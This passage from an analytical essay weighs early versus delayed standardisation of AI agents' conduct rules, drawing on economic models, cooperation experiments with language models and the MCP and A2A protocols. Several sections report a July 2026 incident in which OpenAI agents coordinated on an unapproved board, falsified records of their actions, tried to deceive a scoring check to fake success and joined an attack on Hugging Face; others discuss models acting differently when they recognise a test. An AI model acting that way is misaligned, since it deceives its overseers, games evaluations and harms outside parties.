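If Choi is right, a public body that wants better-informed standards could let firms try different rules and promise to help pay for switching to a common standard once the results are known. Firms would then have less reason to agree hastily for fear that they could never agree later, so the body would not need to forbid early agreement.

Choi also warns against judging these decisions by how they turn out. If two technologies prove equally good, the trial will look like a waste, although it may have been sensible beforehand. If everyone agrees early, nobody finds out what the rejected technology was worth, so an early standard is hard to criticise afterwards. For this reason, histories of standards probably make early agreement look better than it was.

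### Learning by use and learning by waiting

Users in this model learn nothing just by waiting. If both sat out the first period, they would know no more in the second, and each could expect 5.5 over the two periods, half of what they get by agreeing at once. People who want to postpone agent standards until practice has settled are therefore relying on others to build agents, try rules and bear the losses when rules clash.

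*Irreversible Choice of Uncertain Technologies with Network Externalities* (Choi, 1994) makes the opposite assumption. Technologies change over time, and users learn their current values whether or not anyone has adopted them, so waiting produces information. Users arrive one after another and cannot reverse their choices, and the early ones still commit too soon for the good of everyone. People tend to settle early in both models, but the remedies differ. Firms need to run trials if knowledge comes from use, and to wait if it arrives by itself.

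AI agents involve both kinds of learning. General progress in testing may reveal weaknesses in a bargaining rule that no firm has used, while other weaknesses appear only when agents with real money at stake deal with each other. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds in *Technology Speed Limits*, using AI firms as their example. In their model, a firm learns as time passes and also by scaling a technology up, which it cannot undo. Some side effects appear only after enough people have used the technology for long enough, so a large but brief trial can miss them, as can a small one that runs for years.

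They propose a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how far its interests differ from society's. The proof covers firms that take more of the gains, or bear less of the harm, than society as a whole. For a conduct rule, such a cap might limit the total value of the deals that agents can make under the rule, and rise as audits find no problems. It would be hard to enforce on the open internet, but a marketplace that runs its own servers could impose one now.

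A firm can also run a small pilot and postpone the larger commitment. Tewari (2026) finds in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* that this beats waiting without a pilot exactly when the skills the firm gains are worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari is a venture investor, and his model concerns a firm's own use of AI, not a shared standard. His finding fits Choi's point that an idle firm learns little, though a pilot of a conduct rule needs at least one willing partner.

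### When a government should step in

In Choi's model, users choose for themselves at the start. A government usually steps in later, when one standard is already ahead, and Cabral and Kretschmer ask which standard it should then support. In their model, which builds on work by the economist W. Brian Arthur, users arrive one at a time and choose between two standards. Each prefers one standard but also values a large network. Once one standard is far enough ahead, everyone joins it, even users who prefer the other. The better standard is the one most users would prefer if network size didn't matter. The government knows that most users prefer one of the two, but not which one.

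A very impatient government, which cares only about current users, should back the leading standard at once, because each new user who joins the larger network benefits more people. A very patient government, which cares almost entirely about future users, should wait until the leader is about to win permanently, then support the lagging standard just enough to halve the lead. For example, if the leader is ahead by ten users, the government should steer the next five to the lagging standard.

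Helping the standard that fewer people have chosen can make the better standard more likely to win. If the leader is better, it will probably still win after a delay, and if it got ahead by luck, the rival gets a second chance. Suppose that 60 per cent of users prefer the better standard and that a lead of four users decides the matter. Without intervention, the better standard wins about 84 per cent of the time. This rises to 85 per cent if the government steps in when the lead reaches two and cuts it to one, and to 89 per cent if it waits until the lead is about to reach four and cuts it to two. Waiting helps because the government has seen more choices by then and uses its one intervention just before the outcome is decided.

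The US Air Force once did something similar, though perhaps not on purpose. In the 1970s, observers expected it to buy Boeing aircraft as tankers and cargo planes. Instead, it ordered about sixty military versions of McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 airliner, which kept Boeing's rival in production longer.

Patience in this model depends on the technology as well as on politics. Cabral and Kretschmer say colour television in the 1950s called for patience, because the winning standard would serve viewers for decades. Digital audio tape called for much less, because something else was likely to replace it soon. Agents' message formats may also be replaced soon, while a system for identifying who is responsible for an agent could last as long as a television standard. Cabral and Kretschmer suggest that moderately patient governments back neither competing standard. They think the different paths that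 Europe and the United States took on mobile telephony may reflect different degrees of patience.

A patient government also needs to see which standard is ahead, and it may not be able to if firms keep their agents' conduct rules secret.

### What the models leave out

AI agents change faster than the technologies these economists had in mind. In his two-user model, Choi assumes that a technology is worth the same in both periods, so what users learn in the first stays true in the second. But a rule that works between today's agents might fail between next year's. Suppose there is some chance that a new generation of agents makes the trial results irrelevant, so that both values are drawn again. In the base case, with θ = 0.5 and s = 6, a one-in-ten chance is enough to eliminate the gain from trying both. Early agreement is risky too, because the agreed rule may also lose its value. The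 possibility of such changes favours rules whose value depends little on how capable agents are, and standards that firms can change cheaply.

Choi's model also leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose two companies' agents try one rule that gains the companies 10 but harms their customers by 12, and another that gains the companies 7 and harms nobody. The companies will conclude that the first works better. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology whose dangers society discovers over time, and find that adoption should be gradual. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They study the adoption of technologies such as generative AI rather than the choice of a standard, but their warning also applies to standards. The faster agents improve, the more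 a bad shared rule could harm people who never agreed to it.

The third omission, and the most serious for conduct rules, is that none of these models includes users who look for ways to exploit a technology once others have adopted it. The value of a bargaining rule depends partly on how agents respond to it. During a small trial, nobody may bother to look for loopholes. Once the same rule governs a large share of trade, finding a loophole becomes profitable, and capable agents may search for one without being told to cheat. The trial would then have overstated the rule's value, and the error would be largest for the rules that are easiest to exploit.

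Choi's two users also want the same things, so talking is enough for them to agree, whereas buyers and sellers want different rules for dividing a gain. Choi does consider one source of conflict, an advantage for whoever adopts first, and finds that it makes later agreement harder and early agreement more attractive. He also notes that if a technology is probably poor but might be excellent, everyone would like somebody else to try it. An unusual conduct rule could go untested for the same reason, even if firms as a group would gain from knowing how it performs.

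### Two quantities to look for

Although the models have gaps, they reduce much of the dispute about timing to how much people can learn about agents before wide use and how fast the switching cost s grows.

Testing technologies before use can be worth far more than learning from use. In the base case, trying both technologies beats early agreement by only 0.25. If users could discover both values in a laboratory first, they would pick the better technology and expect a total of 16 over the two periods instead of 11. Even a test with a one-in-ten chance of revealing the values would be worth 0.5, twice as much as the trial, before subtracting the cost of the test. If good tests of conduct rules exist, the dilemma is much milder than Collingridge supposed.

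Regulators already face this choice with other products. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a regulator that tests a product, releases it once the regulator is confident enough, and withdraws it if later evidence is bad enough. The best amount of testing depends partly on how fast people learn before and after release. In the United States, a drug takes twelve years on average to get from the first laboratory tests to approval, while the Boeing 737 MAX airliner was tested for less than two years before certification. Two crashes that killed 346 people then revealed a flaw that the tests had missed.

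Learning within standards bodies is measurable too. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2025) uses IETF records to estimate how fast IETF authors learn whether their project will become a standard. But they are learning what a committee will accept, and a committee can accept a rule that agents later exploit.

A trial can last longer if the cost of switching, s, grows slowly. In the base case, a trial is worth running only if s is below 7 when the trial ends. If s starts at 4 and grows by a quarter each year, firms have about two and a half years to try rival rules and act on the results. If s doubles each year, they have less than ten months.

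## How much can be learned about agents before they are widely used

In Choi's model, a laboratory test that revealed which technology was better could be worth far more than a trial between firms. For conduct rules, the value of testing depends on how much people can learn about agents before thousands of firms rely on them. Researchers can prove results about any agent that meets stated conditions, run experiments on existing language models, or study what agents have done when their owners ran them in large numbers. Proofs remain valid, although agents may not meet their conditions. Experimental results have gone out of date quickly. In two series of models, the rate of cooperation changed by more than 40 percentage points in little more than a year.

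### What proofs can settle

Some results about programs that read each other's code hold no matter how capable the other program is. A more capable opponent may search for proofs faster, but it can't make a false statement provable in a sound system, so it can't exploit program B. Greater capability doesn't help against program A either, because program A only compares texts.

These proofs assume that each firm runs the code it shows and that an agent can do nothing except choose a move. Both assumptions are less safe for more capable agents, because an agent that writes software well may be able to replace its program after the opponent has read it, or alter the record of what it did. During the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, some agents worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. A standard that relied on these proofs would also need some way to protect the code and the records.

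Other results, such as Tennenholtz's theorem that many unequal bargains can be stable, hold only for agents that care only about their own payoff. If owners tell their agents to be fair, or if agents care how copies of themselves do, some of those bargains may not be stable. Even when the theorem applies, it does not show which of the many stable bargains agents will reach.

### Language models as authors of the programs

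Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play such games. They first showed models 239 existing programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with comments and descriptive program names removed, and 84 per cent of the time with every name in the code scrambled. Models did worse on programs that make random choices.

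That accuracy is good but well short of proof. An agent that judged its partners this way would misjudge one program in eight, and real opponents might deliberately write misleading code.

In another experiment, Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote the programs itself. Two agents built on it played each other ten times, and each could see the other's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents told to deceive did not score much better than their opponents. The researchers then simulated what would happen if the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, an honest population and a deceptive one were both stable. In a game where players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense, the agents told only to maximise their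 score displaced the other two types.

Even with a single model, a result from the prisoner's dilemma did not carry over to a slightly richer game. The experiment also gave every program its opponent's true code, which firms may never reveal. But after the first round of submissions, the programs used that code less, and the agents instead adapted to what they had already seen of their opponents. Commercial agents could do some of that from a record of past deals.

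### Four ways to support cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four devices that agents can use without reading each other's code: repeated dealings with the same partner, a reputation that new partners can see, a mediator and a contract.

With the payoffs used earlier, a contract could require anyone who defects against a cooperating partner to pay that partner 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator would then yield 2 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector would yield 3 instead of 0. Each agent would get 3 points by cooperating, whatever the other does, and at most 2 by defecting. A mediator can achieve the same result. It cooperates for both agents if both let it decide for them, and if only one does, it defects for that agent. An agent therefore never does worse by letting the mediator decide than by defecting on its own.

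Tewolde and colleagues prove that each device can work for self-interested agents in any game where some outcome is better for everyone than a stable outcome of the original game. Repetition and reputation also require that another round be likely enough. But universal defection remains stable too. For example, if each agent expects the other to reject a contract, neither loses anything by rejecting it. The theorem gives no reason to expect one device to work better than another.

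In practice they worked very differently. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, a small Qwen model, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and had every combination play four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. In the table, 0 per cent is what the models would earn if they all defected, and 100 per cent is what they would earn if they all cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which users switch to the models that score best.

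| Device | All six equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including past partners' own histories | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Nobody could have derived this ranking from the theorem. In the reputation games, extra information made cooperation rarer, and models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 per cent, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 56 per cent, with a wide margin of error.

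These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a standard for contracts between agents. However, the experiment applied the agreed payments automatically, and firms cannot count on that happening in practice. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for later ones.

### From one generation of models to the next

Without any device, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of these games, and the newer models almost never did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes an earlier change in the same direction. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, but Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated. One might conclude that each generation is more selfish than the last.

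*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) contradicts this with a larger experiment, which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

| Series | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) | 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini) |
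| Google's Flash models | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) | 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) | 56.8% (Gemini 3) |

All six played against the same set of 16 models, so a difference in partners cannot explain why the two series moved in opposite directions. Affonso's headline figure for OpenAI is a fall to 1.5 per cent, but that compares a Mini model with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The largest models are harder to judge because they faced only fixed programs, once in each setting. The paper's trial counts are also inconsistent, with 54,560 trials listed for one part of the experiment and 51,906 for the whole.

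Average cooperation rates don't show how agents behave when they know an interaction is about to end, which matters for temporary rules. Affonso told the models that each game would last ten rounds, and a purely self-interested player defects in a round it knows is the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments. A conduct rule with a fixed expiry date would therefore be much riskier among agents that behave like Gemini 3 Pro, and a committee that had tested only Claude would not have known this.

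Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, found more continuity between older and newer models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a simulated population of twelve players, attitudes that scored well spread until only one remained. If all three attitudes started with equal numbers, the aggressive one would win a third of the time by chance. It won 2 per cent of the time with strategies by Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an earlier study.

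The two findings are compatible. Affonso measured how often a model chooses to cooperate, while Zúñiga Bolívar asked for both kinds of strategy and measured which does better. That depends largely on the game, so it probably changes more slowly than how often a model cooperates.

Rankings of developers have not lasted. Vallinder and Hughes found in 2024 that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cooperative of three models in a game about donating to others, and OpenAI's GPT-4o the least, according to Zúñiga Bolívar. In Zúñiga Bolívar's own study, the most cooperative model came from OpenAI. A firm that chose a supplier because its agents were cooperative might have to choose again a year later.

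### The same model under other instructions

The same model can behave differently in different experiments. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026). In Affonso's experiment, it cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated, and 22 per cent after its partner had defected. The experiments used different prompts and a different mix of games, and it is unclear what caused the difference in results.

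Zúñiga Bolívar varied the wording of the prompts. In one condition, two-thirds of the population started out aggressive, so aggression would win about 67 per cent of runs by chance. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote strategies for an explicit game, aggression won 24 per cent of runs, but it won 65 per cent when the prompt described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, without terms from game theory. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to criticise and rewrite its first drafts raised aggression's share of wins from 12 to 59 per cent. Aggression also did better when players made mistakes. With one in ten intended moves reversed, it won more than half the runs for every model and every prompt.

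How much an agent remembers can also affect how often it cooperates. In *The Memory Curse*, the OpenAI model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it could see one past round, but 25 per cent when it could see 80. Other models in the same experiment almost always cooperated, however many rounds they could see.

Experiments also give conflicting results on how language models respond to changing partners. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. No language model's rate fell by more than 5 percentage points, and two models, Llama and Phi, cooperated more when partners changed. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, by contrast, changing partners removed more than half of the models' gains from repetition.

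Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appears in two of these experiments, cooperated about 70 per cent of the time in Affonso's repeated games and almost never in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games. Repetition probably explains part of the gap, and the instruction to maximise its own points may explain some of the rest. A firm that buys an agent will choose its instructions, its tools and how much it remembers. The underlying model's cooperation rate in an experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the finished agent will behave, and a conduct rule that works only if agents cooperate at some typical rate would be unsafe.

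### Larger and mixed groups

Most of these games have two or three players. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote 9,216 strategies for three games. Half the strategies were meant to serve the agent's own interests, and half the group's.

In one game, the agents share a resource such as a forest. If they all take a modest share, they remove half the wood each round and it grows back in full. If they all take twice as much, nothing is left after one round. The game's regrowth formula implies that the forest shrinks towards nothing if a third or more of the agents keep taking the double share.

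The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of others who had scored better. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the group as a whole did badly. Another of the games shows why. An agent can keep 1 point or contribute it, and each contribution is doubled and split equally among all the players. A contributor gets back half a point in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, the two sizes in the simulation, and so loses almost twice as much in the larger group. In both groups, everyone would end up with 2 points if all contributed and 1 point if nobody did.

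This finding should still hold as models change, because it follows from the payoffs and from people's tendency to copy what works. It applies less clearly to agents that follow a cooperation standard, because a standard would let agents identify one another and make contracts, while Willis and colleagues' agents were anonymous and could not communicate.

Evidence on agents from different developers is mixed in quality. Affonso had different companies' models play each other, as did Tewolde and colleagues, while Zúñiga Bolívar simulated each model's strategies separately. Academics can run such studies on models that anyone can pay to use, but testing finished commercial agents together would require their owners' help. The SIPRI essay suggests that the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency) or the industry's Frontier Model Forum could help coordinate these tests.

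### Cooperation that nobody had planned

An incident in July 2026 produced the most detailed record so far of agents cooperating on a large scale. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of those later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

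The agents organised themselves quickly, with more than 50 taking part within a few hours. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their work. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had taken on work that traced back to that coordinator. The agents also developed their own rules for managing shared work, using words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP.

Advocates of waiting can cite this as evidence that agents may work out conduct rules in days, without a committee. But the rules served a purpose the agents' owner would have rejected. Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fake success. Effective cooperation between agents can be bad for everyone else, so a cooperation standard also has to cover when agents should refuse to help each other.

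The incident reveals much less about bargaining. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Most of the rest came from copies of a single internal model that had largely the same goal, unlike a buyer's agent and a seller's agent from different companies. The agents also may not have discovered how to cooperate on their own, since OpenAI says it let agents delegate work and communicate in some of their training and evaluation tasks.

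METR also acknowledges that it lacked some of the data and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though it says these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes.

A small test would probably have missed all this. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would start such a board. A test with 100 agents would have a 1 per cent chance of including one, while a run with 30,000 would have a 95 per cent chance. Some behaviour is too rare to show up except in very large runs, where it can spread to agents that would never have started it.

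### When a model recognises a test

Experiments on cooperation rely on the assumption that a model behaves in the laboratory as it would in use. A similar assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while the tests lasted. A language model might behave differently in tests even if nobody designed it to. A prisoner's dilemma with points and lettered options does not resemble a purchase order, and models' training data includes a great deal about the game. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that familiarity with the game is one reason models did best in it.

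Suppose a model cheats in 10 per cent of real deals but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Testers would see it cheat in 1 per cent of tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

None of these experiments measured the effect directly, but the July agents show that beliefs about a test can shape behaviour. Many of them reasoned at length about how OpenAI would score their work. METR reports that they expected a check described in a paper about the test. Much of their joint effort went into trying to get past this check by deception, although OpenAI apparently had not put it in place.

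Zúñiga Bolívar's disguised prompts come closest to a remedy, and they made Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies much more successful. But the disguise also changed the task, and a model can recognise a familiar game without recognising that it is being tested. Testers could instead build their cases from real transactions and compare the results with a sample of later deals. This would show how far to trust laboratory results, but the comparison would have to wait until agents had done some real trading.

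### How long each kind of knowledge lasts

The durable facts are mostly about incentives, and the short-lived ones are about particular models.

| Question | Earliest good source | What makes the answer out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Can a rule work for self-interested agents? | Proof | Agents that break the proof's conditions |
| Does a setting reward selfish strategies? | Calculation, then experiment | New payoffs or a different group size |
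| How often does a model cooperate? | Laboratory test | The next version, or new instructions |
| Which device works best in a mixed group? | Laboratory test | Possibly the next generation of models |
| What do very large numbers of agents do together? | Developers' large internal runs | New models or a new mix of agents |
| How do agents treat a rule once large sums depend on it? | Commercial use | New agents, or newly discovered loopholes |

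NIST took 252 days after launching its initiative to produce ten principles. Affonso's figures show that a cooperation rate measured at the start of such a process could be badly wrong soon after it ends. Drafters can partly avoid this problem by writing a test into the standard instead of a result. The standard might require an agent to honour contracts in a set of trial deals, and to pass again whenever its owner changes the model or its instructions. Affonso's games are publicly available, so repeating such tests on each new model need not cost much, but the cases would have to change often enough that models could not learn them.

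Repeated testing would still not answer the last question in the table. Researchers can measure how a model plays when they tell it to maximise points, but they can't know what thousands of firms will tell their agents to do, or how hard those agents will search for loopholes when money is at stake. These unknowns may matter most for rules about dividing a gain.

Developers can learn about large groups of agents earlier than anyone else because they run tens of thousands of agents before release. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI described this publicly after the attack. A standards body would need access to developers' internal records to learn such things in time to use them.

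## How fast agent practice hardens and what changing it costs

Agents will keep interacting while a standards body gathers evidence, and their practice may settle before the body is ready. In Choi's model, firms should try rival rules only if they can still afford to switch when the trial ends. Several research groups have measured how quickly language-model agents settle into a shared habit and how many dissenters it takes to break it. Their simulations leave out the cost of new code and contracts. The best evidence on that cost so far is the short history of two message protocols, MCP and A2A.

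### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied whether agents would form a convention if nobody set one. They used the naming game, in which two players each pick a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, each player gains 100 points, and if they differ, each loses 50. The researchers usually ran 24 agents on copies of one language model and paired them at random. Each agent could see both players' choices in its last five interactions and its own score. The researchers didn't tell the agents that they belonged to a group, and rewarded them only for matching their current partner.

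The names were ten letters of the alphabet, which each agent saw in a new random order every time. Matches were rare at first, but one letter became more common and soon every agent used it. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 agreed by round 15, after an average of at most about 30 interactions per agent. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agreed at a similar pace, and agents could also agree on one letter out of 26. A busy commercial agent might complete 30 deals in an hour, so a habit of this kind could form long before a committee first meets.

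The letters were equally good, so each should have won about equally often, but some won much more often. To find out why, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from half. Groups of these agents nevertheless tended to settle on M.

The preference appeared only in an agent's third interaction, so a developer who tested fresh agents would not have found it. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Agents almost always repeated a letter that had just matched, so small asymmetries like this one grew as the game went on.

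The researchers then tested how hard it was to overturn a convention. They filled every agent's memory with one letter and added some agents that always played the other. When there were enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched. The share needed was 2 per cent in one Llama 3 group, or about one agent in 48, and 67 per cent in one Llama 2 group. In similar experiments with people, it was about 25 per cent.

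Within each model, it took more committed agents to overturn the letter that the group favoured than to overturn the other letter. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the less favoured letter drifted to the other one without any committed agents. Similarly, if a standards body adopted a conduct rule that ran against the agents' leanings, the agents might abandon it without anyone pushing them to.

### Copied or discovered

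Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, offered a simpler explanation. Language models' training data includes text about naming games, so the models may just reproduce the published result. When Barrie and Törnberg showed a model the instructions, it identified the game as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match was to repeat it. They also thought agreement was trivial in a game where players keep the name that last worked.

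In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery's team asked several models whether the instructions described one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. Agents that played as if they had one opponent and kept their first successful letter would have made group agreement harder, because different pairs would have kept different letters. Memorisation also does not easily explain why a few committed agents could overturn an agreement the group had already reached.

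This reply is fairly convincing, but whether agents learn to coordinate from textbooks or from each other hardly matters for timing. Commercial agents will run on models trained on the same textbooks, and their habits will form just as fast.

Bin Tareaf (2026), who was not on the original team, provided a more useful check in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. He ran the naming game on 12 open-weight models, most of them small, again with 24 agents and ten names. Ten of the 12 models formed conventions. But every agent saw the names in the same order, which made it easier for similar agents to start with the same name. When each agent had its own order, seven of the eight models tested still agreed in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth agreed in two runs out of three. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the order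 from the start, so their results don't share this flaw.

Bin Tareaf also added committed agents to groups running nine of the models. The table gives the smallest tested share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half the runs.

| Committed agents needed | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2 |
| 30% | 2 |
| 40% | 3 |
| More than 40% | 2 |

These conventions were all less fragile than Llama 3's, but whether one formed at all could depend on trivial details. Groups running Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, formed conventions 90 per cent of the time when a sentence described each agent's character, and never when a table gave the same information. Agents in two products that run on the same model may therefore settle on conventions at very different speeds.

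### Larger groups and uneven networks

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that populations of agents became more predictable as they grew. To simulate large groups with less computation, they recorded how likely each model was to choose either of two words after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. Early luck could decide which word won in a small group, whereas the model's bias towards one word decided it in a large group. With one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that chose the favoured word rose from 63 per cent to 100 per cent as the groups grew.

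Models also differed in which option they favoured. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups running Alibaba's Qwen or Microsoft's Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups running GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his".

These findings weaken the argument for waiting because use will reveal the best rules. Neither word was better, so the simulations can't show whether agents would abandon a bad rule for a good one. They do show that a very large population can converge on the same choice every time for reasons unrelated to merit. An observer who saw the same result in market after market might well assume it was the best one.

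Real agents will not meet at random, and who meets whom can affect both how quickly they agree and what they agree on. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same recorded choices to simulate up to 100,000 agents on networks. Agreement took up to 12 times as long when each agent had only four partners as when everyone could meet everyone. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won on every network. In the other two, the other word usually won on sparse networks.

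The pattern of contacts mattered more once a convention was in place. On the most uneven network, where a few hubs had far more partners than the rest, the typical share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent if they occupied the hubs, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they had the fewest partners. A large retailer or marketplace would probably be a hub. If agent commerce resembles this network, a handful of such firms could change a settled practice that thousands of small firms together could not change.

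Practice can also harden without agents agreeing on a single rule. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave 16 agents three partners each and arranged them in eight different networks. Where the agents formed clusters with few links between them, they kept using several different letters. A longer memory helped these networks settle sooner, but into the same divided state. Agents in different industries might likewise end up with different conventions that work well until a buyer from one industry deals with a seller from another.

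Every group in these studies ran on a single model, whereas a cooperation standard has to work between agents from different makers. The agents also shared the same goal and could drop a letter without losing anything. The results therefore show how fast expectations can form, but they provide little evidence about rules for dividing a gain. The nearest thing to evidence from outside a game is OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and they also had largely the same goal.

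### Two protocols and a foundation

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024. MCP connects an agent to tools and data, such as a company's customer records, while A2A connects agents to each other. MCP's software kits had 97 million downloads a month by early 2026, according to the newsletter AI Central. That figure overstates the number of users, because automated systems may download the same kit each time they rebuild a program.

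The behaviour of competitors is better evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba each launched a platform for business agents within two weeks, and all three used MCP. AI Central points out that the platforms run on different chips and models and have almost nothing else in common. Huawei's came with more than 5,000 ready-made MCP components. A protocol becomes entrenched largely through components like these, because somebody would have to revise or replace each one if the protocol changed.

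A2A followed a similar course. Google announced it on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partners, and on 23 June handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, dates Google's first published code to 25 March, so the protocol went from first code to neutral ownership in three months. NIST took about three times as long to get from launching its initiative to its ten principles. A2A's developers released version 1.0 in March 2026.

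In August 2026, A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the move as protection against control by a single vendor. IBM, which had designed a rival protocol, now includes A2A in its agent software. Neutral ownership gives firms like IBM less reason to maintain an alternative, so it probably makes entrenchment both faster and less dangerous.

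Anthropic and Google attached no certification scheme or conditions of use to their protocols, so, AI Central argues, they have no say over how others use them. Early on, they could have required adopters to meet some minimum standard of honest conduct, though fewer firms might have joined. Anyone who wants to add such a requirement now will have to persuade firms that have already adopted the protocols without it.

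### A hundred and fifty backers, five users

A2A's supporters say that more than 150 organisations back it. According to a caption in Rijo's article of 12 November 2026, only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. Both statements can be true because support and use are different measures.

The larger number is a count of organisations that support the project. A software company can support it by lending its name or by adding an A2A option that few customers switch on. This number also has no denominator, so it doesn't show what share of firms have stayed away. The smaller number is a count of users within a particular group of AI firms, and 22 is too few to represent the thousands of businesses that might run agents.

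Google, Amazon and Microsoft have supported A2A by building it into services their customers already pay for, which makes it easy for those customers to adopt. But developers who can use A2A may still prefer another protocol. Rijo reports that the advertising industry's technical body, IAB Tech Lab, built example buying and selling agents that mainly use MCP and use A2A for conversational queries.

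Neither count measures how many messages pass between agents of different companies, or how much software and how many contracts depend on them. Those numbers determine what it would cost to leave. If the smaller figure is at all typical, most AI firms could still choose another protocol without first abandoning A2A.

### From A2A 0.3 to 1.0

Version 1.0 of A2A was incompatible with the version before it, so it offers a rare view of how much work a change takes. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide *A2A v1.0*, by the developer Rohit Ghumare (September 2026), lists the differences. The main ones are below.

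| | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's address | One address on its card | A list of addresses in order of preference |
| The command to send a message | message/send | SendMessage |
| A task in progress | working | TASK_STATE_WORKING |
| The type of content | A label called "kind" | No label, because the field's own name shows the type |
| A fuller card for known partners | A separate entry on the card | An entry under "capabilities" |

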